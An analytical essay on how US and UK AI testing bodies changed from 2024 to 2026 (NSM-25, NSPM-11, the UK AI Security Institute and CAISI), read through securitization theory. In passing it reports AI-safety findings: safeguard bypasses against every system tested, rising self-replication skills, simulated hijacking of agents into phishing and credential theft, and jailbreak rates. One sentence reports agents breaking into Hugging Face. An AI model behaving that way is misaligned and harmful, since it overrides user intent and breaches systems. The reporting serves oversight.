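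It is less certain that the NNSA built the "rapid systematic" testing that Biden had asked for. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*, an undated description of a $28.4 million project, lists the agency's limited AI infrastructure among the problems to fix because it "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". The work also depended on good relations with the companies. During a later dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an NNSA spokesperson told the Exchange Monitor that, on Trump's instructions, the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology.

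It is unclear whether the NSA had its classified cyber testing ready by February 2025. Agencies had to report their progress to the president, not to the public, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether an agency missed a deadline or met it in secret. On the test of secrecy, the split made a practical difference, because o1's cryptography results are public while the findings on what Claude knew about nuclear weapons are not.

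### Two clauses that anticipated later policy

Most of section 3.1 covered the inputs to AI progress, such as skilled workers, chips and electricity. Two of its instructions look more significant now than they probably did in 2024.

In section 3.1(e)(iii), Biden gave the Energy Department 180 days to launch a pilot project to examine how well "federated AI and data sources" could be used to train, fine-tune and run models at frontier scale. In a federated system, data and computers stay in several places and are linked by a network. The idea suited the department, which has 17 national laboratories. A year later, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, his AI programme at the same laboratories.

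However, the department's ambitions predated the memorandum. The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) presents the pilot as part of a broader effort that included the FASST initiative, through which the laboratories hoped to build the world's most powerful integrated AI systems for science, security and energy. The pilot was only a study of performance and efficiency. It shows that officials were considering frontier-scale training at the laboratories before Trump returned to office, but Biden had not ordered them to build a frontier model.

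In section 3.1(e)(v), Biden told the State, Defense, Energy and Commerce departments and the intelligence agencies to use their existing powers to "make public investments" in strategic AI technologies, at home and abroad. They also had to consider whether they needed new powers to do so. Ten months later, the US government took a stake in Intel.

The clause on "public investments" shows that an administration with a strong interest in civilian oversight already regarded investment in AI as a matter for defence and intelligence agencies, along with the Commerce Department. But the clause gave agencies no money, and "public investments" can mean grants, loans or research contracts. On the test of money or ownership, the justification for a later government stake was partly in place under Biden, although he did not mention buying shares in companies.

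### The rules for the government's own use of AI

Since US AISI could not judge the government's own security uses of AI, something else had to. Biden's answer was a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It covered AI in national security systems, which are the computer systems that the government uses for intelligence, military command and similar work. It prohibited nine kinds of use, including:

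- making the final decision on a person's immigration status, including asylum
- working out a person's religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometric data alone
- estimating civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and trained human oversight
- removing a human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons

Some of the other prohibitions added little. Agencies could not use AI to "unlawfully" suppress free speech or "unlawfully" disadvantage people because of their race or religion, but the law already prohibited this. The bans on automated immigration decisions and on removing humans from nuclear decisions were more useful because they did not depend on what a court might call unlawful.

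The framework allowed a second, larger group of "high-impact" uses, subject to conditions. These included tracking people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action, classifying somebody as a suspected terrorist, and using AI as the only means of producing a finished intelligence analysis. For any of these uses, an agency had to document the expected benefits and risks, test the system in realistic conditions, and, where practicable, have somebody outside the development team review it. It also had to train the operators, check for harmful bias, and monitor the system once it was in use. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

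According to the copy of the framework in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these minimum practices for up to a year and renew the waiver. One permitted reason was that a practice would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to put the reason in writing, consult civil-liberties staff or other relevant officials, and tell the national security adviser within three days. The public would get a yearly count of the waivers.

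This left the agencies largely policing themselves. They would carry out the assessments, find the reviewers and grant the waivers, and nobody outside the government could enforce the rules in court. Autonomous weapons fell under a separate Pentagon directive. Even so, the framework was some evidence against securitization. In the strict version of the theory, a security threat frees officials from ordinary rules, but Biden added rules for military and intelligence agencies and told them to publish much of what they did to comply.

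After Trump rescinded the framework, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, credited it with "concrete steps" to protect people's rights, namely the prohibited uses, the extra scrutiny for high-impact uses and the minimum practices (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026).

### Sixteen months under Trump

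Trump left NSM-25 in force in January 2025, and it outlasted the order that had produced it. The think tank CFR concluded, however, that his review of Biden's AI policies would have to include it. In April 2025, WilmerHale's *Assessing Throughlines in the Trump Administration’s AI Regulatory Approach* (2025) described it as the most obvious of Biden's AI directives still in effect.

The same analysis found support for US AISI among the companies that it tested. In their comments on Trump's planned AI strategy, some AI companies asked him to preserve the institute so that it could continue third-party testing and help develop safety benchmarks. They argued from security as much as safety, since they expected AI systems to have growing implications for national security. Because the companies used national security to defend civilian safety work, it is hard to treat the two as opposing camps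 in early 2025.

The memorandum's survival is evidence that Trump was in no hurry to replace it, but not that agencies were still following all 80 or so of its instructions. Shaw had pointed out before the change of president that Trump could tell agency heads to stop carrying out parts of it without publishing anything.

Trump replaced the memorandum on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which appears to include the companion framework.

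| Subject | NSM-25 (October 2024) | NSPM-11 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models before public release | US AISI leads voluntary tests | No instructions |
| Testing AI for the government's own security use | Each agency evaluates what it plans to use | The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence propose standard methods |
| Limits on the government's use | Nine prohibited uses, plus conditions on high-impact uses | No censorship, "ideological bias", or unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
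| Companies' control over what they sell | No comparable rule | No company may disable or materially change a system without the government's approval |
| Foreign AI experts | A national security priority to attract them | No instructions |
| Secrecy | Classified annex | A new classified annex, due within 90 days |

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) gave two reasons for the change: NSM-25 had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates", and it had encouraged a dangerous dependence on single suppliers. The first complaint presumably refers to the provisions on bias and civil rights, which Shaw had expected Trump to remove. The second has little support in the text of NSM-25, where Biden told officials to promote competition and make it easier for inexperienced contractors to bid. It makes more sense as a complaint about what had happened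 in practice. By June 2026 the Pentagon was in a legal fight with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of Claude, and Breaking Defense reads the new memorandum's contract terms as aimed mainly at Anthropic.

Those terms are the biggest addition. Trump told the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against his policy. An agency head can waive this requirement for up to a year. Waivers under NSM-25 had let agencies avoid a safeguard, while those under NSPM-11 let them keep using a supplier that the president's policy would otherwise exclude.

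### Did the security agencies take over testing?

In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz interpret the change from Biden's AI policy to Trump's differently. Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, contrasts Biden's system, which sent frontier models to a civilian standards body, with a new approach that "brings testing in-house". Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change apart from the rhetoric, noting that both presidents wanted human commanders to remain responsible for what AI does.

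If Nguyen is right, NSPM-11 is strong evidence of securitization on the test of authority. But his contrast conflates two kinds of testing. US AISI tested models that companies were about to release to the public, whereas the tests in NSPM-11 are for AI that soldiers and intelligence officers will use. Biden had explicitly kept US AISI out of those tests, which were already done in-house. Trump had the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence standardise them.

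The change to public-release testing was less conspicuous. Biden had addressed NSM-25 to the commerce secretary, among others, and given US AISI a long list of duties. Trump left the Commerce Department out of NSPM-11 altogether. By then US AISI had become CAISI, which continued to work. NIST reported in May 2026 that the TRAINS Taskforce had grown under CAISI's leadership to include more than ten agencies. But CAISI lost the presidential instruction that had made it the government's main contact for developers, and NSPM-11 did not give that role to anyone else. Three days before signing NSPM-11, Trump had addressed frontier model testing separately in Executive Order 14409.

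It also seems too strong to say that Trump removed all the safeguards. He ordered a new policy for governing AI in national security systems, due by 3 September 2026, and told officials to keep it as close as was appropriate to the rules for civilian agencies. But he gave them few instructions on what it should contain, whereas Biden had published his prohibitions on the day he signed NSM-25. EPIC's objection that NSPM-11 provides no framework to replace Biden's therefore seems only partly right. EPIC also makes the good point that NSPM-11's promise to respect the privacy of "American citizens" ignores noncitizens, whom the Constitution also protects.

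Some observers even saw NSPM-11 as a step towards caution. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* notes that Trump's earlier directives had no comparable ban on unlawful surveillance. The comparison with Trump's own record is fair, but the framework he was rescinding had gone a good deal further. *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes the change as a move from deregulating the AI industry to integrating it with national security.

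The Fudan description fits the text of NSPM-11 fairly well. Trump justified the memorandum by citing the need for "technical overmatch against our adversaries". He also offered AI companies protections, such as shared threat intelligence and help with vetting staff, that resemble what the government already gives defence contractors. In framing and authority, NSPM-11 is closer to threat-based securitization than anything in NSM-25. The legal evidence of securitization is still weak, because Trump relied on contracts and on partnerships with "willing" companies instead of emergency powers.

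In the summer of 2026, the NSA's access to unreleased models still depended on developers' willingness to provide it. Biden had assigned the classified cyber tests to the agency's AI Security Center, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center (NSA, *Super Intelligence Security Center*). In August, Defense One (2026) reported that the NSA was talking to frontier AI companies about access to their models. An NSA official did not disclose whether any developer had let the agency examine a model before release, and "access" could mean only using a model through the company's own service.

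## What changed when the UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute?

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, the UK's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed UK AISI the AI Security Institute. He announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of ministers, generals and diplomats. Kyle also changed the institute's partners and its list of subjects, and he described its purpose to a more military audience than before. The institute stayed in his civilian ministry and gained no power over AI companies.

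### What Kyle added and dropped

*Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government press release that accompanied his speech, gives the details. UK AISI would assess the risks of frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. It would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home office, the interior ministry, to study problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It would also work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Its work would not cover bias or freedom of speech.

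| Subject | Founding plan, November 2023 | Announcements of February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Included | Included, with Dstl and the NCSC as partners |
| Crime | Cybercrime | Also fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team |
| Bias | Included, as an effect on society | Excluded |
| Loss of control | Included | Included |
| Defence and intelligence bodies | A source of expertise | Named partners |
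| Power to stop a release | None | None |

Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", although his own department called the announcement a "reset". In his written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". That is fair for the work on weapons and cyberattacks, but not quite right for bias, which the founding plan included. However, the two joint tests that UK AISI published in late 2024 reported no results on bias, so Kyle probably dropped a subject that the institute had promised to study rather than a large existing programme.

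In a letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was dealing with bias outside the institute. He mentioned the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects to reduce discrimination by AI systems, and the department's work on AI assurance, meaning checks that a system is safe and trustworthy enough to use. Both may be worthwhile, but neither involves testing frontier models for bias before their release, and nobody seems to have been given that job.

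Excluding freedom of speech from the institute's remit was odd, because the institute mostly tested models for dangerous capabilities. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the staff "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". At the same conference that day, JD Vance accused European governments, including Britain's, of suppressing speech. Kyle may well have had the Americans in mind, in which case this part of the renaming was more diplomacy than securitization.

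### An existential threat with no emergency powers

Other parts of the Munich speech come much closer to a securitizing move. Kyle said that AI could endanger the British people, their way of life and the country's sovereignty. He also said that state-sponsored hackers were already using AI to write malicious code, and that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs".

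However, he did not ask for anything that ordinary politics would forbid. He promised that testing was "not a barrier to market access" and would not block innovation. He also did not attribute all the danger to an enemy, telling both the conference and Onwurah that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious people using them. The speech's framing is therefore fairly good evidence of securitization, but the lack of any request for exceptional legal powers is evidence against it.

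The most worrying passage was about secrecy. Kyle had told UK AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, but he said "we can't discuss these results publicly", though Britain would share them with its allies. Only two months earlier, the institute had published o1's scores for each task.

### What the institute has published since

In practice, UK AISI continued to publish its findings. By October 2026, its website featured a study of how well openly available models could carry out cyberattacks. The study named two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. These look like the sort of results that Kyle had said the government could not discuss.

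The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 is the institute's fullest public account of its testing and draws on tests of more than 30 models. On average, models could complete about half of the institute's apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. The testers also found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried. The report describes trends across the field rather than scoring each company, so readers learn less about any one model than they did from the joint reports of 2024.

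It is harder to judge whether the institute became more secretive about biology. Kyle announced in Munich that models had reached PhD-level performance on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time in 2024, but UK AISI had already kept its detailed biology findings out of its joint tests that year. The public record therefore shows less detail about individual companies' models but no clear growth in secrecy overall. Outsiders cannot tell how much the institute passes to allies without publishing it.

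The institute's research on loss of control grew after the name change. In July 2025 UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside research on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* also covered loss of control, reporting that success rates on tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute would have had little reason to fund this work if it cared only about hostile states and criminals, because people could lose control of an AI system without anyone intending harm.

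The institute also kept studying AI's effects on society. It published a large set of experiments in the journal *Science* on how chatbots persuade people, continuing the work on manipulation in its founding plan. It kept producing more technical work too. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports on guidance the institute published that October about gaps in how developers train and evaluate frontier models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and says several other national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, its free software for running tests.

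### Money, staff and a vanishing ministry

If the government had made UK AISI an arm of the security services, its budget and chain of command should reflect that. The Taskforce that preceded it started with £100 million. In November 2026, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Budget added £500 million to the £200 million from the last spending review. That money also has to pay for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so the institute's share is unclear. The government now presents frontier testing and national cyber defence as one item of spending, which is itself a mild sign of securitization.

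Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the Taskforce, was still chair when the institute was renamed. Kyle claimed that the UK had the largest team in any government working on AI's capabilities and risks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute has been good at attracting technical staff, although it pays less than the private sector.

UK AISI's parent department changed more than the institute did. Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology within days. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS* (2026) reports that it merged with the business department, while the culture department took over digital policy. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes this as scattering responsibility for technology across government. *Government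 admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reports that ministers admitted in September that parts of the old department had still not been reassigned. At the end of November, UK AISI's website still listed it as part of the abolished department.

This is untidy, but civilian departments inherited the technology ministry's work, so authority has not moved to defence or intelligence. The NCSC does now appear alongside UK AISI more often. For example, the two bodies jointly issued the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), and they are working out how the government should respond to serious incidents involving AI agents.

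### The critics and the defence

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, criticised the renaming because of the partnership with Dstl. She took it as a sign that the British government was turning to frontier AI for defence, and warned that "security" could become a label for superficial checks used to approve such systems before they are ready. She argued that using frontier models for defence could weaken national security, because the models have cyber vulnerabilities and adversaries can extract sensitive information from their training data.

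Khlaaf reads more into the partnership than the official texts support. Kyle gave Dstl the job of helping to assess what frontier models can do in dual-use science, such as chemistry and biology, and did not ask UK AISI to approve anything for military use. Khlaaf's other demand, that evaluation should be insulated from industry partnerships, is harder to answer, because the government announced a commercial agreement with Anthropic in the same press release.

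The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, wanted the AI Security Institute to look at more than security. It objected to the exclusion of bias, which it thought would leave real harms to the public unaddressed. Khlaaf instead wanted stricter security testing than she expected the AI Security Institute to do. On bias, the critics have the stronger argument, because Kyle pointed to no other body that would examine frontier models for it.

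Hogarth's defence was that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security". The institute's founding plan mostly supports him. Muller (2025), in *Contesting the AI-Cybersecurity Nexus*, also gives him some unintentional support. She traces British policymakers' merging of AI with cybersecurity to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, more than two years before the institute changed its name. She criticises them for this because she thinks it favours private companies' visions of the future over democratic oversight.

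Muller also notes that some people use "AI safety" for guarding against misuse and "AI security" for protecting systems from new threats. By those definitions, much of what Kyle called security was safety work. The new name reflects what ministers wanted to emphasise more than the work staff did.

### Agreements with the companies

The agreement with Anthropic came from a separate new body, the Sovereign AI unit, and concerned economic growth more than testing. The government and Anthropic would share ideas on using AI in public services and scientific research, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, looked forward to exploring how its assistant Claude could help government agencies. In July 2025, OpenAI signed a memorandum with the government that had similar aims and also included closer work on security research. UK AISI later expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind through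 a research memorandum.

Judged by money and ownership, these agreements look like industrial policy. The difficulty is that the government hopes to use and promote the products of the companies whose models it tests. It also needs their cooperation, because it has no legal right to see a model before release.

The US government exposed this weakness in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the White House, through the Office of the National Cyber Director, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models until American agencies had tested them. An official said the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure first, and that it could ask "because they're American companies". Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new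 AI models*, this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model.

UK AISI regained access after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports the reversal. On 12 October, the British government confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest models, following work with developers "and the US Government". By December, the institute had found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours.

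The 17 days are better evidence of securitization than most of what Kyle announced in Munich, but they show securitization by the US. For a while, a White House security office decided what a British civilian body could test. At least one company seems to have complied, although the office issued no order and used no emergency power.

### The bill that did not arrive

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. That November, Kyle said the planned bill would make the companies' voluntary testing commitments legally binding and turn UK AISI into an arm's-length body, with more independence from ministers. This would have changed the institute far more than the renaming did. The government delayed the bill in 2025 and had still not introduced it in December 2026.

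Ministers sent mixed signals in autumn 2026. In September a spokesperson said that the government should not assume existing rules would "always be sufficient" (Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026)). Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) found the government struggling to agree on how far new rules should go. In October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". By 2 December the government's policy was to seek international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

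Four days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a frontier AI law altogether. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* that he opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release, because Britain might lose access to the most advanced models. Officials similarly feared that UK AISI might lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator were created.

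Reynolds has a point about Britain's dependence, though Britain had already lost access once that autumn without passing any law. A British statute probably could not force an American company to hand over a model it does not sell in Britain. But the Labour MP Liam Byrne argued that Parliament can set the terms for AI that companies sell there, and most developers would presumably be reluctant to give up the British market.

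That week, the minister for business declined to require testing before release, although Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, had just called for it to become the norm. She wanted more of what UK AISI does, which fits badly with the idea that the security services are taking over.

The government may yet get some of these powers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament had not passed by the end of November. The bill mainly tightens cyber rules for essential services such as hospitals and water companies. But according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the government added a clause in October that would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. That would be a big change from voluntary access, and it fits poorly with what Reynolds said in December.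 Burnham's office did not mention such a power when it described the bill on 30 November. An act of Parliament is ordinary politics under the strict definition of securitization, though the Paris School would be wary of such wide discretion in a cybersecurity law.

### From national security to human control

In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which had first met a year earlier, also dropped "safety" from its name, but it did not adopt "security". It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. If the British government had wanted to spread the security label abroad, this was an obvious chance, but the members chose scientific terms instead.

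Cavanaugh and Camilleri think UK AISI should now rely less on early access to models. They want it to help build a British industry of independent AI testers, and to act as an honest broker in international research because it belongs to neither AI superpower. Burnham has given it a version of the broker role. He plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, and UK AISI is to publish proposed international standards for the members to discuss. He has also offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries.

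Burnham's case for urgency came largely from the institute. Its directors set out the growing risks in a four-page letter, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which Burnham had them publish on 30 November. They believed that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, though they "remain highly uncertain", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

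Burnham turned this into the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants to protect human control in general, rather than Britain's sovereignty and way of life as in Kyle's speech, so this is an attempt at macrosecuritization, or at least the beginning of one. The measures he wants are mild by comparison, consisting of open reporting of risks and incidents and independent experts who can check what developers do. Reynolds described the AI race as largely a competition between the US and China, the same obstacle that Sears blamed for earlier failures to rally states around a threat to humanity. Burnham's audience is the G20, whose leaders will not meet under British chairmanship until November 2027.

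## What changed when the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI?

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced that US AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The change removed "safety" from the institute's name less than four months after Peter Kyle put "security" in the name of its British counterpart. Officials had considered a name that kept "safety". Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), published five days before the announcement, describes an early draft of the press release that gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before.

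### Lutnick's complaint about national security

In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

Lutnick's complaint fits deregulation much better than securitization. He argued that officials had used the danger as a pretext for imposing rules on companies, whereas an official making a securitizing move would have stressed the danger. His argument is close to Wæver's worry about abuse of the word "security", and his remedy was less government control. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he had said at an awards ceremony a week earlier that people needed somewhere to check whether a model was safe, but "we're not going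 to regulate it".

US AISI had no power to regulate or censor anything, so it is hard to see what Lutnick objected to there. He was most likely objecting to the compulsory reporting under Executive Order 14110, but Trump had already revoked that order in January.

In the same statement, Lutnick promised that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". Paulo Carvao, who writes on AI policy at the Harvard Kennedy School, called this language "somewhat contradictory". The two promises are compatible if Lutnick objected to national security as a reason to restrict American companies, but not as a reason to investigate foreign ones. His list of duties for CAISI suggests he meant roughly this.

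### The duties before and after

The table compares US AISI's work and duties at the end of Biden's term, including those from NSM-25, with CAISI's after the renaming.

| | US AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Home agency | NIST | NIST |
| Legal status | Voluntary, with no power over releases | Voluntary, with no power over releases |
| Agreements with developers | Anthropic and OpenAI | The same two, later renegotiated, plus Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI from May 2026 |
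| Risks covered | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, models acting autonomously, and sometimes privacy and civil rights | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Adversaries' models | Not among its founding tasks | Their capabilities, their use abroad, hidden "backdoors" and foreign influence |
| Partner agencies | Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health | Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies |
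| International role | Work with other countries' institutes through a network | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and secure US "dominance" of AI standards |

Testing arrangements barely changed. CAISI would still lead unclassified tests under voluntary agreements and serve as the companies' main contact in government. The companies wanted such a contact, and Carvao notes that in March 2025 OpenAI had asked the White House to reimagine the institute as a single "front door" to the federal government. On the test of authority, the renaming is evidence against securitization because a civilian standards agency kept the work.

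The main omission from Lutnick's list is models that act autonomously, which Biden had told US AISI to test for in NSM-25, a memorandum that was still in force. The words "such as" left CAISI free to study other dangers, but "demonstrable" discouraged work on dangers that nobody had yet shown to be real. The British government, by contrast, kept loss of control on its list when it renamed its institute, and later paid for more research on it. Risk-based securitization relies on precaution, which means acting before anybody can demonstrate the harm, so Lutnick was moving away from it as well as from regulation.

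The new duties concerning adversaries, by contrast, gave CAISI an enemy to study, which is a feature of threat-based securitization. They also gave it an international role that sounds closer to trade negotiation than to science. In practice, CAISI still seems to work with other countries' testers. NIST's website has since carried a list of good practices from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and CAISI has tested a model jointly with UK AISI.

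MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson pointed to CAISI's work on security vulnerabilities and on the risks of both American and foreign models. A month later, Carvao (2025) saw the "one-letter shift" from AISI to CAISI as a sign of deeper change. In his view, the government had moved away from reducing long-term risks and answering to the public, and towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

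Carson is right about the testing and Carvao about what the government now wanted from it, but they disagreed less than this suggests. The day after Lutnick's announcement, Carvao had found the emphasis on standards reassuring and urged Congress to fund CAISI permanently. He worried that "security" covers technical and operational problems but not AI's effects on society, which "safety" can include. US AISI's published tests had concentrated on capabilities and safeguards too, so the change probably affected what the body might have studied more than what it was already doing.

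### TRAINS and the AI Action Plan

CAISI works with the security agencies partly through TRAINS, the interagency taskforce it inherited from US AISI. According to NIST, each member lends its specialists and equipment, and the members work together to design new tests, assess risks to national security and red-team models.

The TRAINS taskforce had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026, which shows that more of the government wanted a part in testing AI for security risks. This growth is not good evidence that defence or intelligence agencies had taken control, because CAISI led the taskforce as it grew.

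In July 2025 Trump published America's AI Action Plan, which gave CAISI the additional tasks of working with leading American developers, studying frontier models from China and publishing its evaluations of them. The plan also called on the government to prepare for failures of AI systems, with "prudent planning" to minimise the damage to critical services (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026). NIST, including CAISI, was to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to include AI in their standards and response frameworks.

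The plan mixed two ways of talking about security. Its task on Chinese models was framed around a rival, while its task on incidents was framed in the language of risk, since complicated systems can break without a rival's involvement.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI published its first major evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, or standardised tests, including public ones and private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies.

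The staff also tried to "hijack" AI agents with malicious instructions that would divert them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

| What CAISI measured | What it found |
|---|---|
| Ability | The best US model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost | One US model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks |
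| Hijacking | Agents using R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions |
| Jailbreaks | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the US models |
| Propaganda | DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |

The findings on hijacking and jailbreaks are useful to anyone who plans to use these models, in any country. CAISI was fair to DeepSeek in using R1-0528, the company's most secure model, for both tests. But the jailbreak gap, 94% against 8%, matters less than it appears to. DeepSeek lets people download its models, and CAISI noted in a later assessment that people who run such a model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. The American safeguards can also be bypassed, since UK AISI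 has found a way around those of every system it has tried. The 8% figure covers only one common technique, and a determined attacker would succeed more often.

There is a good case that the evaluation served trade rivalry as much as safety. It covered prices, which matter mainly to customers choosing a product, and CAISI also reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. Lutnick used the results to promote American AI, saying that it "dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Carvao had suggested in June that the Commerce Department might use CAISI's work to support its trade and AI diplomacy.

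Rivalry can also distract from other dangers. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) criticises the US and Chinese governments for spending a week in July 2026 arguing about whose models other countries should use, when the more important news was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. The criticism isn't aimed at CAISI in particular, but it applies to any testing programme that chooses which models to test by their country of origin.

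However, CAISI's later work does not read like advertising. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found in November 2025 that Moonshot AI's model was the most capable Chinese model when it came out. In spring 2026 CAISI judged that DeepSeek's V4 Pro had become the most capable Chinese model and was about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

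That evaluation also shows why governments want private tests. NIST reports that V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a software engineering test that CAISI built and kept private, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. One possible reason for the wider gap on PortBench is that developers can train models on public tests, deliberately or by accident. Another is that V4 Pro was worse at software engineering.

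CAISI's measurements therefore look sound, even though politics shaped its choice of subjects and Lutnick's presentation of the results. The framing of the DeepSeek evaluation is evidence of securitization, because it treats a foreign company's products as an adversary's. But Lutnick responded by encouraging people to choose American AI, which is ordinary commercial policy.

### A small budget and no permanent director

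Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its actual funding at about $15 million, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. Transformer reports that UK AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, apparently leaving out the loan. Both comparisons imply a UK AISI budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

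The funding level is evidence against securitization. A government that saw AI as an existential threat would presumably give its testers more than $15 million, unless it planned to do the serious work elsewhere.

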